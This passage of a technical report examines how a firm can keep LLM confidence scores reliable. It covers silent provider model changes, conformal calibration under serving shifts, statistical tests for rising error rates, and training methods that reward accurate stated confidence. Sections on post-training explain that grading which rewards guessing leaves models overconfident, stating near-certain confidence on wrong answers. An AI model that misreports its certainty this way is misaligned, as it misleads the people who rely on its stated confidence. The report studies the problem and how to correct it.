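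OpenAI used to help developers spot such changes by returning a code, the *system fingerprint*, that identified the configuration behind each response. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these fingerprints over two months, using the same prompt and settings each time. The four dated versions they tested each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints, and no single fingerprint accounted for more than 19% of a version's responses. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprints mean, so these results don't show that the answers changed. But a deployer can't use the fingerprints to confirm that a configuration has stayed the same, and OpenAI has since deprecated them.

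### How much coverage a serving change can cost

Doula and Mühlhäuser measured the effect in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. They ran eight open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, in twelve settings that combined three levels of numerical precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). For each setting, they calibrated prediction sets with a 90% target, scoring each candidate answer as one minus its probability. They then applied all twelve resulting thresholds to models running at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5.

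The table averages the results over the eight models. "Matched" means that calibration used the live setting. The next two columns give the average result over the other eleven settings and the result with the worst of them for each model.

| Benchmark | Matched | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions, up to ten options) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
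| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 categories) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing a function on a phone) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

Temperature affects coverage by changing the scores. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. If the second answer is correct, its score rises from 0.70 to 0.80, so a threshold of 0.75 calibrated at a temperature of 1 excludes it.

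This probably explains why the effect was much larger on MMLU-Pro, where the correct answer often wasn't the model's first choice, than on MobileActions. Matched sets on MobileActions contained about one candidate on average, so the first choice was usually right, and a lower temperature only makes the first choice more probable. Even there, the worst mismatch put six of the eight models below 90%, though none below 85%.

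In a second comparison, Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the live precision at 4 bits and averaged over the four live temperatures. Worst-case coverage on DBpedia-14 ranged from 22% to 89% depending on the model, so a deployer can't estimate its own loss of coverage from results for another model.

The averages are better evidence about temperature than about quantization, because nine of the eleven mismatched settings in the table had a different temperature from the live one. The experiment also used the token probabilities of open models, so its figures don't apply directly to APIs that return only text. Agreement scores would change too, since samples vary less at a lower temperature, but these results don't show by how much.

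### Two conservative repairs

Calibrating on a mixture of all twelve settings doesn't solve the problem, because the guarantee then holds only for questions answered in that same mixture. When the live model used a single setting, coverage on MMLU-Pro was just 68.6%. Doula and Mühlhäuser therefore tested two stricter methods.

The first computes a threshold for every setting and uses the highest. Raising a threshold can only add answers to a set, so coverage is at least 90% in each tested setting.

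The second method estimates which setting is in use. It uses half of the calibration data to compute a threshold for each setting at a 5% error target. For a new question, it counts how many answers each threshold would admit. A classifier, trained and calibrated on the other half, uses these counts to pick a group of plausible settings that includes the true one 95% of the time. The method then applies the highest threshold in that group. Its overall error rate is at most 10%, the sum of the 5% target for the thresholds and the 5% chance that the group misses the true setting.

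| Average answers per set | Matched | Highest threshold | Plausible settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| DBpedia-14 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| MobileActions | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The second method produced longer sets than the simpler one because its 5% target raises every threshold. Its coverage on MMLU-Pro averaged 97%, well above what the firm would have asked for.

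Both methods need checked answers from every setting that might occur, so a deployer can't use them to prepare for a configuration that doesn't exist yet. It can still apply the first method to the models it can already reach. If a reseller might switch between two versions without notice, the deployer can calibrate on both and use the higher threshold. If the API names the model behind each answer, the deployer can use a separate threshold for each model and avoid the longer sets that come from using the higher threshold for both.

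### Detecting a change

The firm should store the name of the model that answered, the settings and the confidence score with every reply. If errors rise, it can see whether the rise began with a new model name. But a log can't reveal a change that the provider doesn't report, so the firm also needs to test the model regularly.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap test for any change to a model. It uses short prompts for which the model's two most probable first tokens are almost equally probable. At a temperature of zero, the output varies between these two tokens, but even a tiny change to the model makes it settle on one. In tests on deliberately altered open models, five such prompts with three samples each distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.9. Hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, the test needs a low temperature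 and a visible first token, which rules out models that hide their reasoning and don't let users set the temperature. For open-weight models, a deployer can instead compare the API's answers with those of its own copy, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a method that can detect a quantized substitute.

These tests show that a model has changed, not that its calibration has become worse. The warranty firm can get better evidence about calibration by sending the same 250 old questions each week and comparing the confidence scores. Each run costs about $16, at $0.065 per answer with stated confidence. If the share of answers marked 95% moves from 60% to 75%, the firm has reason to doubt its old threshold even before checking any new answers. It should first run the set several times with no known change to learn how much the scores normally vary.

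Stable scores don't rule out a rise in errors, which only checked answers can reveal.

A provider could remove much of the uncertainty by proving which configuration it runs. Ristea and Mavroudis describe *attestation*, in which protected hardware signs each response together with a record of the weights and software that produced it. Attestation requires the provider to cooperate and to use equipment that would be expensive to run at commercial scale.

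### How many checked answers reveal a rise from 5% to 8%?

Suppose 5% of the firm's delivered answers were wrong until last month, and the rate is now 8%. Let $p_0 = 0.05$ and $p_1 = 0.08$. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the usual approximation gives

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 \approx 383.$$

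An exact binomial calculation gives about 400 answers. The firm would expect 20 errors among them at the old rate and 32 at the new one, and it raises the alarm at 28 or more. Checking 400 answers at €5 each costs €2,000. Detecting the rise 90% of the time takes about 600 answers.

This assumes the firm knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate both rates from separate samples of equal size, it needs about 830 answers from before the change and 830 from after.

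Testing both versions on the same questions requires fewer questions, because differences between questions cancel out. If 4% of the answers change from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, about 340 questions are enough. The firm can do this before a planned switch, while both versions are available, but after a silent change it can do so only if it has kept the old answers.

The firm also shouldn't repeat the 400-answer test every day, because with enough attempts it will eventually get a false alarm. A *sequential test* allows for continuous checking. In Abraham Wald's version from the 1940s, the firm keeps a running score that compares how well the two rates explain the $k$ errors among $n$ checked answers:

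$$L = k\ln\frac{0.08}{0.05} + (n-k)\ln\frac{0.92}{0.95} \approx 0.470\,k - 0.032\,(n-k).$$

Each wrong answer adds 0.470 to $L$ and each right one subtracts 0.032. The firm raises the alarm when $L$ reaches $\ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77$, and concludes that the error rate is still 5% when $L$ falls to $\ln(0.20/0.95) = -1.56$. The test can end after as few as six answers if all are wrong, or 49 if all are right. On average, it takes roughly 250 answers if the rate is 8% and 190 if it is 5%, though it can take much longer.

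Wald's test suits a change on a known date, such as a switch to a new version. For a change that could come at any time, the firm can use a *CUSUM* chart, which resets the score to zero whenever it falls below zero and raises an alarm when it reaches a higher limit. With a limit of 4, false alarms occur about once in 8,000 checked answers, and the chart detects a rise to 8% after roughly 400.

The delay matters more if staff check only a sample. If they check one delivered answer in ten, about 4,000 answers go out before the alarm. The higher error rate adds 120 wrong answers to these, which cost the firm €4,800 at €40 each. Checking every answer would shorten the delay but cost far more in normal months.

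### Recalibrating at each change

When the provider changes the model, the firm has to recalibrate before it can rely on the guarantee again. Checking 500 new answers costs €2,500. With 60 days' notice, staff need to check eight or nine answers a day to finish before the provider withdraws the old model.

The firm can reuse part of its earlier work. The old questions and their correct answers remain valid as long as the warranty terms haven't changed, and staff need to check only the replies that differ in meaning from ones they have already checked. If the new version gives the same answer to 400 of the 500 questions, staff have 100 left to check, which costs €500. The firm still has to record the new model's confidence for all 500, because the scores can change even when the answer stays the same.

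Recalibration is harder for a substitute model that answers only after a refusal. If 2% of questions go to the substitute, the firm would need 25,000 questions to collect 500 of the substitute's answers. The firm could run the ordinary calibration questions on the substitute instead, but the questions that a safety classifier declines are unlikely to resemble them. Sending the declined questions to an employee is simpler and, at €5 each, adds €100 to the cost of every 1,000 questions the firm asks.

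## How does an outside layer compare with calibration built in by training?

An outside layer corrects confidence after training, and the firm has to refit it whenever the provider changes the model. The provider could instead train the model to state its confidence accurately.

### Why training makes models overconfident

Providers train a language model in two main stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant, often with the help of *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

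Pre-training tends to leave token probabilities well calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a reason in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Pre-training minimises the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the training text. If the model's higher probabilities were systematically too high, scaling them down would reduce this average, so training should already have scaled them down. The paper also reprints OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which show close calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

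Newer open models follow the same pattern. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an ECE of 0.108 for the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.167 for Qwen2.5 14B and 0.238 for Gemma 3 27B. When Llama chose the same answer before and after post-training, the intermediate layers of the two versions largely agreed, but the post-trained version ended up more confident. Fitting a single temperature on checked answers reduced the ECE to 0.015 for Llama and 0.023 for Qwen, so much of the damage was a uniform inflation of confidence that is easy to undo with token probabilities.

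Kalai and colleagues blame part of the problem on how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and declining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who tune models to score well on such tests therefore reward guessing.

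They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing then earns

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive only if $p > t$. The warranty firm, which loses €40 on a wrong answer and €5 on a check, needs a threshold of 87.5%. Its benchmark would deduct seven points for each wrong answer.

This argument explains why models guess, but not why they claim 95% confidence when they do. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the confidence. It trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The trained model was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is consistent with stating almost 100% confidence in every answer. The reward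 did not depend on stated confidence, so training gave the model no incentive to correct it.

This overconfidence was present before reinforcement learning, when the original model had an ECE of 0.53. After training, ECE fell on HotpotQA because the model got more answers right. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Reasoning before answering also inflates the probability of the final answer. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, sampled 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models. At least 94% of the answer tokens had a probability above 0.99. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different answer, the model switched its answer at least 92% of the time, again with a probability close to 1. The probability of the answer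 token therefore mostly measures how clearly the reasoning points to that answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

On CommonsenseQA, *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model directly on example answers, reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.168 to 0.060 with 500 examples, while reinforcement learning reduced it only to 0.148. But reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 81.3%. A provider that competes on accuracy would therefore choose reinforcement learning, even though it leaves the model more overconfident.

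### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues add confidence to the reward. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence $q$ after each answer. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

A wrong answer stated with 95% confidence loses 0.90 points, while the same answer stated with 30% confidence loses only 0.09.

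Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. The average reward is then

$$E[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. With accurate confidence the reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The log loss would break this second property. With accurate confidence, the average reward would be $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is −0.19 at $p = 0.5$ and 0 at $p = 0$. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would therefore receive a higher average reward than an answer with an even chance of being right.

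Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. RLCR reduced ECE to 0.03 and raised AUROC to 0.69, with an accuracy of 62.1%. On the six other datasets, its average ECE was 0.21, less than half that of ordinary reinforcement learning, but the model was still far from calibrated.

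A deployer can't reproduce this with a prompt. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model can state its confidence before it starts, when it has only the question, or at the end, when it also has a solution. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains both estimates, each towards a different target. Suppose the model solves a question in six of ten attempts. Training pulls the first estimate towards 60% in every attempt, and the second towards 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the other four.

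They trained two models on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table compares the ECE of the final confidence with the ECE of ordinary reinforcement learning and of their own version of RLCR. Only the first row uses the same kind of question as the training set.

| Questions | 7B: ordinary | 7B: RLCR | 7B: CALIBER | 30B: ordinary | 30B: RLCR | 30B: CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
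| Mathematics | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

On mathematics, CALIBER raised the 7B model's AUROC from 0.502 to 0.806. For the 30B model, CALIBER's AUROC was 0.797, slightly below RLCR's 0.807. These figures are probably a little optimistic for every method, because the researchers used the same questions to choose which stage of training to report and to measure the results.

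Training can also lower ECE without improving how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. One comparison method, in which the model states its confidence only before reasoning, gave the 30B model an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics but an AUROC of 0.508, close to chance.

Matching each estimate to its own target mattered most on unfamiliar questions. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the 7B model did about as well on mathematics, but ECE rose on all three other datasets for both models. The early estimate could help a deployer send a hard question to a person before paying for the reasoning.

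### Why calibration rewards can get stuck

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls the distribution of these values before training the *confidence prior*. In three open models, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong.

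Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for that value and $J$ the average reward over all values. The training signal for value $i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

If the model almost never states 40%, then $\pi_i$ is tiny and training barely makes 40% more common, even where it would earn the highest reward. When one value has probability $1-\varepsilon$, the total size of the training signals for all values is at most $2\varepsilon$.

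When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve, because the model moved between a few high confidence values without learning which answers should get lower ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT builds in calibration with a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses per question and gives each one a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. The training set has equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that it covers the whole range. For wrong responses, CalibSFT trains the model only on the confidence value, to avoid teaching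 it bad reasoning.

The next table gives averages over eight mathematics datasets and eight general ones. All the reinforcement learning used mathematics problems.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | General: ECE | General: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
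| RLCR alone | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT also improved the average ECE and AUROC of four other methods that reward accurate confidence on both kinds of question. Even the best result on general questions in this table has an average gap of 18 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

### Trained confidence against an added classifier

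The fairest test of the two approaches gives them the same questions and a similar amount of training. Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a second 7B model trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B and reached the opposite conclusion.

In the table, "trained" means the confidence RLCR taught the model to state, and "added" means the separate classifier. All the classifiers minimised squared error.

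| Study and model | Training questions | Test questions | AUROC: trained | AUROC: added | ECE: trained | ECE: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| | HotpotQA | Other | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| | Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | Mathematics | Other | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Xu, Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.596 | 0.757 | 0.100 | 0.087 |
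| | HotpotQA | Other | 0.646 | 0.724 | 0.171 | 0.184 |
| | Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.862 | 0.115 | 0.037 |
| | Mathematics | Other | 0.600 | 0.684 | 0.272 | 0.197 |
| Xu, Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.603 | 0.772 | 0.121 | 0.110 |
| | HotpotQA | Other | 0.674 | 0.746 | 0.175 | 0.161 |
| | Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.570 | 0.789 | 0.165 | 0.085 |
| | Mathematics | Other | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.179 | 0.216 |

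In the newer study, the classifier beat RLCR on both measures whenever the test questions resembled the training questions. On other questions, it always ranked answers at least as well as RLCR, but its ECE was lower in only two of four cases.

Xu and colleagues think that earlier classifiers performed worse because they were trained for too long. In their tests, longer training kept reducing the classifier's error on the training questions but worsened its Brier score on unfamiliar datasets from 0.184 to 0.258.

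That explanation is plausible, but RLCR's performance also varies between studies. Its AUROC on mathematics was 0.67 in Damani et al., 0.625 and 0.570 in Xu et al., 0.753 and 0.807 in Finlay et al., and 0.824 in Wang et al. These figures are not strictly comparable because the models and test questions differed. Still, part of the classifier's large lead may come from comparing it with a weak version of RLCR.

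Other evidence also favours calibration built in by training when the questions are unfamiliar. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that separate assessor models tended to give scores near 0.5, and that probes and assessors trained on mathematics did not consistently keep their gains on code and factual questions.

A deployer could build a version of the winning classifier by training an open-weight model on its own checked answers, because the classifier is a separate model that reads the question and the response as text. But the classifiers in these studies also read the full reasoning, which many providers hide, and were trained on thousands of answers. With 1,000 checked answers, the deployer would probably get a weaker classifier and would have to set some of those answers aside for calibration.

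A provider can combine the two approaches. Xu and colleagues used their classifier to score the model's answers during reinforcement learning, then retrained the classifier on the improved model's answers. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, this raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.800. Answering 1,000 questions and scoring the answers took 500 seconds, compared with 555 for RLCR, whose model has to write out its analysis of uncertainty.

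### Trained confidence against an added map

Simple maps do very well when the only goal is a low calibration error. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares them with direct changes to the parts of a network that inflate stated confidence. On four combinations of small models and datasets, Platt scaling reduced ECE from 0.176–0.568 to 0.008–0.036. The best internal adjustment left ECE at 0.018–0.103, higher than Platt scaling in all four cases. However, Platt scaling had the advantage of being fitted to half of each dataset's checked answers.

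In work from 2017 and 2019 cited by *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling also often did better than label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than 100% certain.

A map that keeps answers in the same order of confidence can't improve their ranking. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The best temperature for one model's stated confidence was about 47.9, which squeezed values between 50% and 100% into a range from 50% to 62% but left the model's risk curve unchanged.

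### Accuracy signals inside the network

A provider can also use information that never appears in the model's text. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for such information in open models from three families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times and recorded the share of right answers. They then trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to predict that share from the network's state before it began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80.

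A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when prompted only for a rating. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of internal values. The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04 in every layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Comparing ten directions for each signal gave angles close to those between random sets of directions. The network therefore contained information about its likely accuracy that its stated confidence hardly reflected.

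When the model was asked for an answer and a confidence rating in the same request, the direction for high confidence pointed partly away from the direction for high accuracy, with a similarity as low as −0.63. The similarity reached +0.26 when the prompt requested only a rating. This gives deployers another reason to try asking for confidence in a separate request, although the experiment used questions that the model had not yet answered.

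Miao and Ungar then used the first probe to set a target confidence for each question and shifted the network's internal values until its stated confidence matched. On the MATH dataset, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. SteerConf, which uses only prompts with more cautious or more confident wording, left ECE at 0.463, 0.243 and 0.195 for the same three models, in that order. Miao and Ungar's figures use each question's average confidence over 50 generations, so the confidence stated in a single reply would be less accurate.

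*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar gap in ranking. In models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, linear probes had an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. Nobody outside the leading companies can check whether their largest models have the same internal signal.

A deployer can get part of this information through repeated sampling. It can also draw 50 samples, but without an answer key it can measure only how often they match. Disagreement among the samples shows that the model is uncertain, but if the model makes the same mistake every time, the samples will agree. An internal probe might detect such a mistake.

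The probe was also limited, explaining about 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions. Miao and Ungar did not compare it with agreement, so the size of the deployer's disadvantage is uncertain. That disadvantage may be small on familiar questions, where Zollo and colleagues' predictor worked almost as well with a small outside model's embeddings as with the model's own internal activity.

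### The case for training

Training can change which answers get high confidence, and this determines how many questions a firm can answer automatically. In the earlier example with 29% wrong answers and a 10% limit on selective risk, the firm could answer 0.2% of questions with an AUROC of 0.61 and 39% with an AUROC of 0.78. CALIBER and CalibSFT achieved improvements of about that size on mathematics. A firm can also get a better ranking from samples, judges or classifiers, but has to pay for them on every question.

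A trained model can also act on its confidence while it works. If it estimates a 40% chance of being right, it can search for another document, check a calculation or ask the customer for the model number. An outside layer usually acts only after the answer is complete, and can then deliver it, withhold it or start again.

Calibration built in by training also helps everyone who uses the model, while an outside layer helps only the customers of firms that build one. Most people who ask a chatbot about their warranty have no calibration set and no staff to check the reply. If the model states 60% when it has a 60% chance of being right, they can use that figure to decide whether to phone the manufacturer.

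### The case for an outside layer

Calibration depends on the population of questions, and the provider doesn't know which questions the warranty firm will ask. Suppose a trained model is perfectly calibrated on the provider's tests. Half of the answers it marks 80% are about general knowledge, and 90% of those are right. The other half are about contracts, and 70% of those are right, which makes 80% right overall. The warranty firm asks only about contracts, so for its customers the model is overconfident by ten points.

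All the trained models above show this problem. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 elsewhere. CALIBER's was 0.028 for the 7B model on mathematics and 0.296 on SimpleQA. The direction of transfer is also hard to predict. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that training on HotpotQA improved confidence on medical cases, but training on medical cases did not improve it on HotpotQA.

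The firm also decides what counts as a right answer. A reply that doesn't say the repair must be booked might pass a provider's test but cost the firm €40. Unlike training, conformal and selective methods can give the firm a bound on its own error rate, as long as their assumptions hold.

A local check of a well-trained model can be small. If 80 of 100 checked answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right, the margin of error is about eight points. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for learning from small samples. Its confidence predictors used 25 to 500 examples and transferred well between datasets in the same domain, but much less well between domains such as factual recall and mathematics.

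Checking becomes harder as models improve because errors become scarce. At 97% accuracy, 1,000 checked answers contain only about 30 wrong ones to learn a ranking from. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) note in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* that the makers of GPQA spent around $120,000 on 398 difficult questions. They instead impair a copy of the model until it becomes unsure about easy questions, train a probe on that copy, and use the probe on the original. A provider could do this, but a deployer without access to the weights could not.

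The two approaches work best together. Better training gives the firm a more useful ranking, and the firm can then use its own checked answers to find a safe threshold on that ranking.

### Fine-tuning through the provider

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which changes its weights without revealing them. In 2025, OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, and customers could write the scoring program. This program could compute the RLCR reward from the model's stated confidence and an answer key. Providers allow fine-tuning only on certain models, so the firm should confirm that its exact model is eligible before planning around this option.

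Supervised fine-tuning is simpler, and the firm could build CalibSFT's targets from text alone. Ten samples for each of 1,000 questions would cost $640 at the price used above for Claude Fable 5.2, plus the staff time to check answers that differ. But a provider's service may not let the firm train on the confidence in a wrong response without also training on the response.

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of question can make it worse on others. CalibSFT alone improved Qwen3-8B's ranking on mathematics but lowered its AUROC on general questions from 0.657 to 0.612. When Damani and colleagues added a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR on mathematics, accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without that round. A firm that answers only warranty questions might accept such a loss, but it would still have to calibrate the fine-tuned model as a new one, on answers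 held out from training.

### Choosing a model that guesses less

The easiest way for a deployer to benefit from better training is to pick a different model. Two equally knowledgeable models can still differ in how often they guess when they don't know the answer.

Suppose two models each answer 700 of the firm's 1,000 questions correctly. The first answers 60% of the other 300 wrongly and declines the rest, which makes 180 wrong answers and 120 declined questions. The second answers only 5% wrongly, which makes 15 wrong answers and 285 declined questions. If each declined question costs €5 in staff time and each wrong answer costs €40, the first model costs the firm €7,800 and the second €2,025. Checking every answer would cost €5,000, so the first model would be worth using only with an outside layer that caught many of its wrong guesses.

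A low rate of guessing doesn't prove that a model is useful, because a model that declined every question would never guess. A public test of factual recall may also rank the models differently from a test on warranty questions, because the warranty model has the relevant terms in its prompt. The firm can compare the candidates by giving each one the same 250 warranty questions and counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals.
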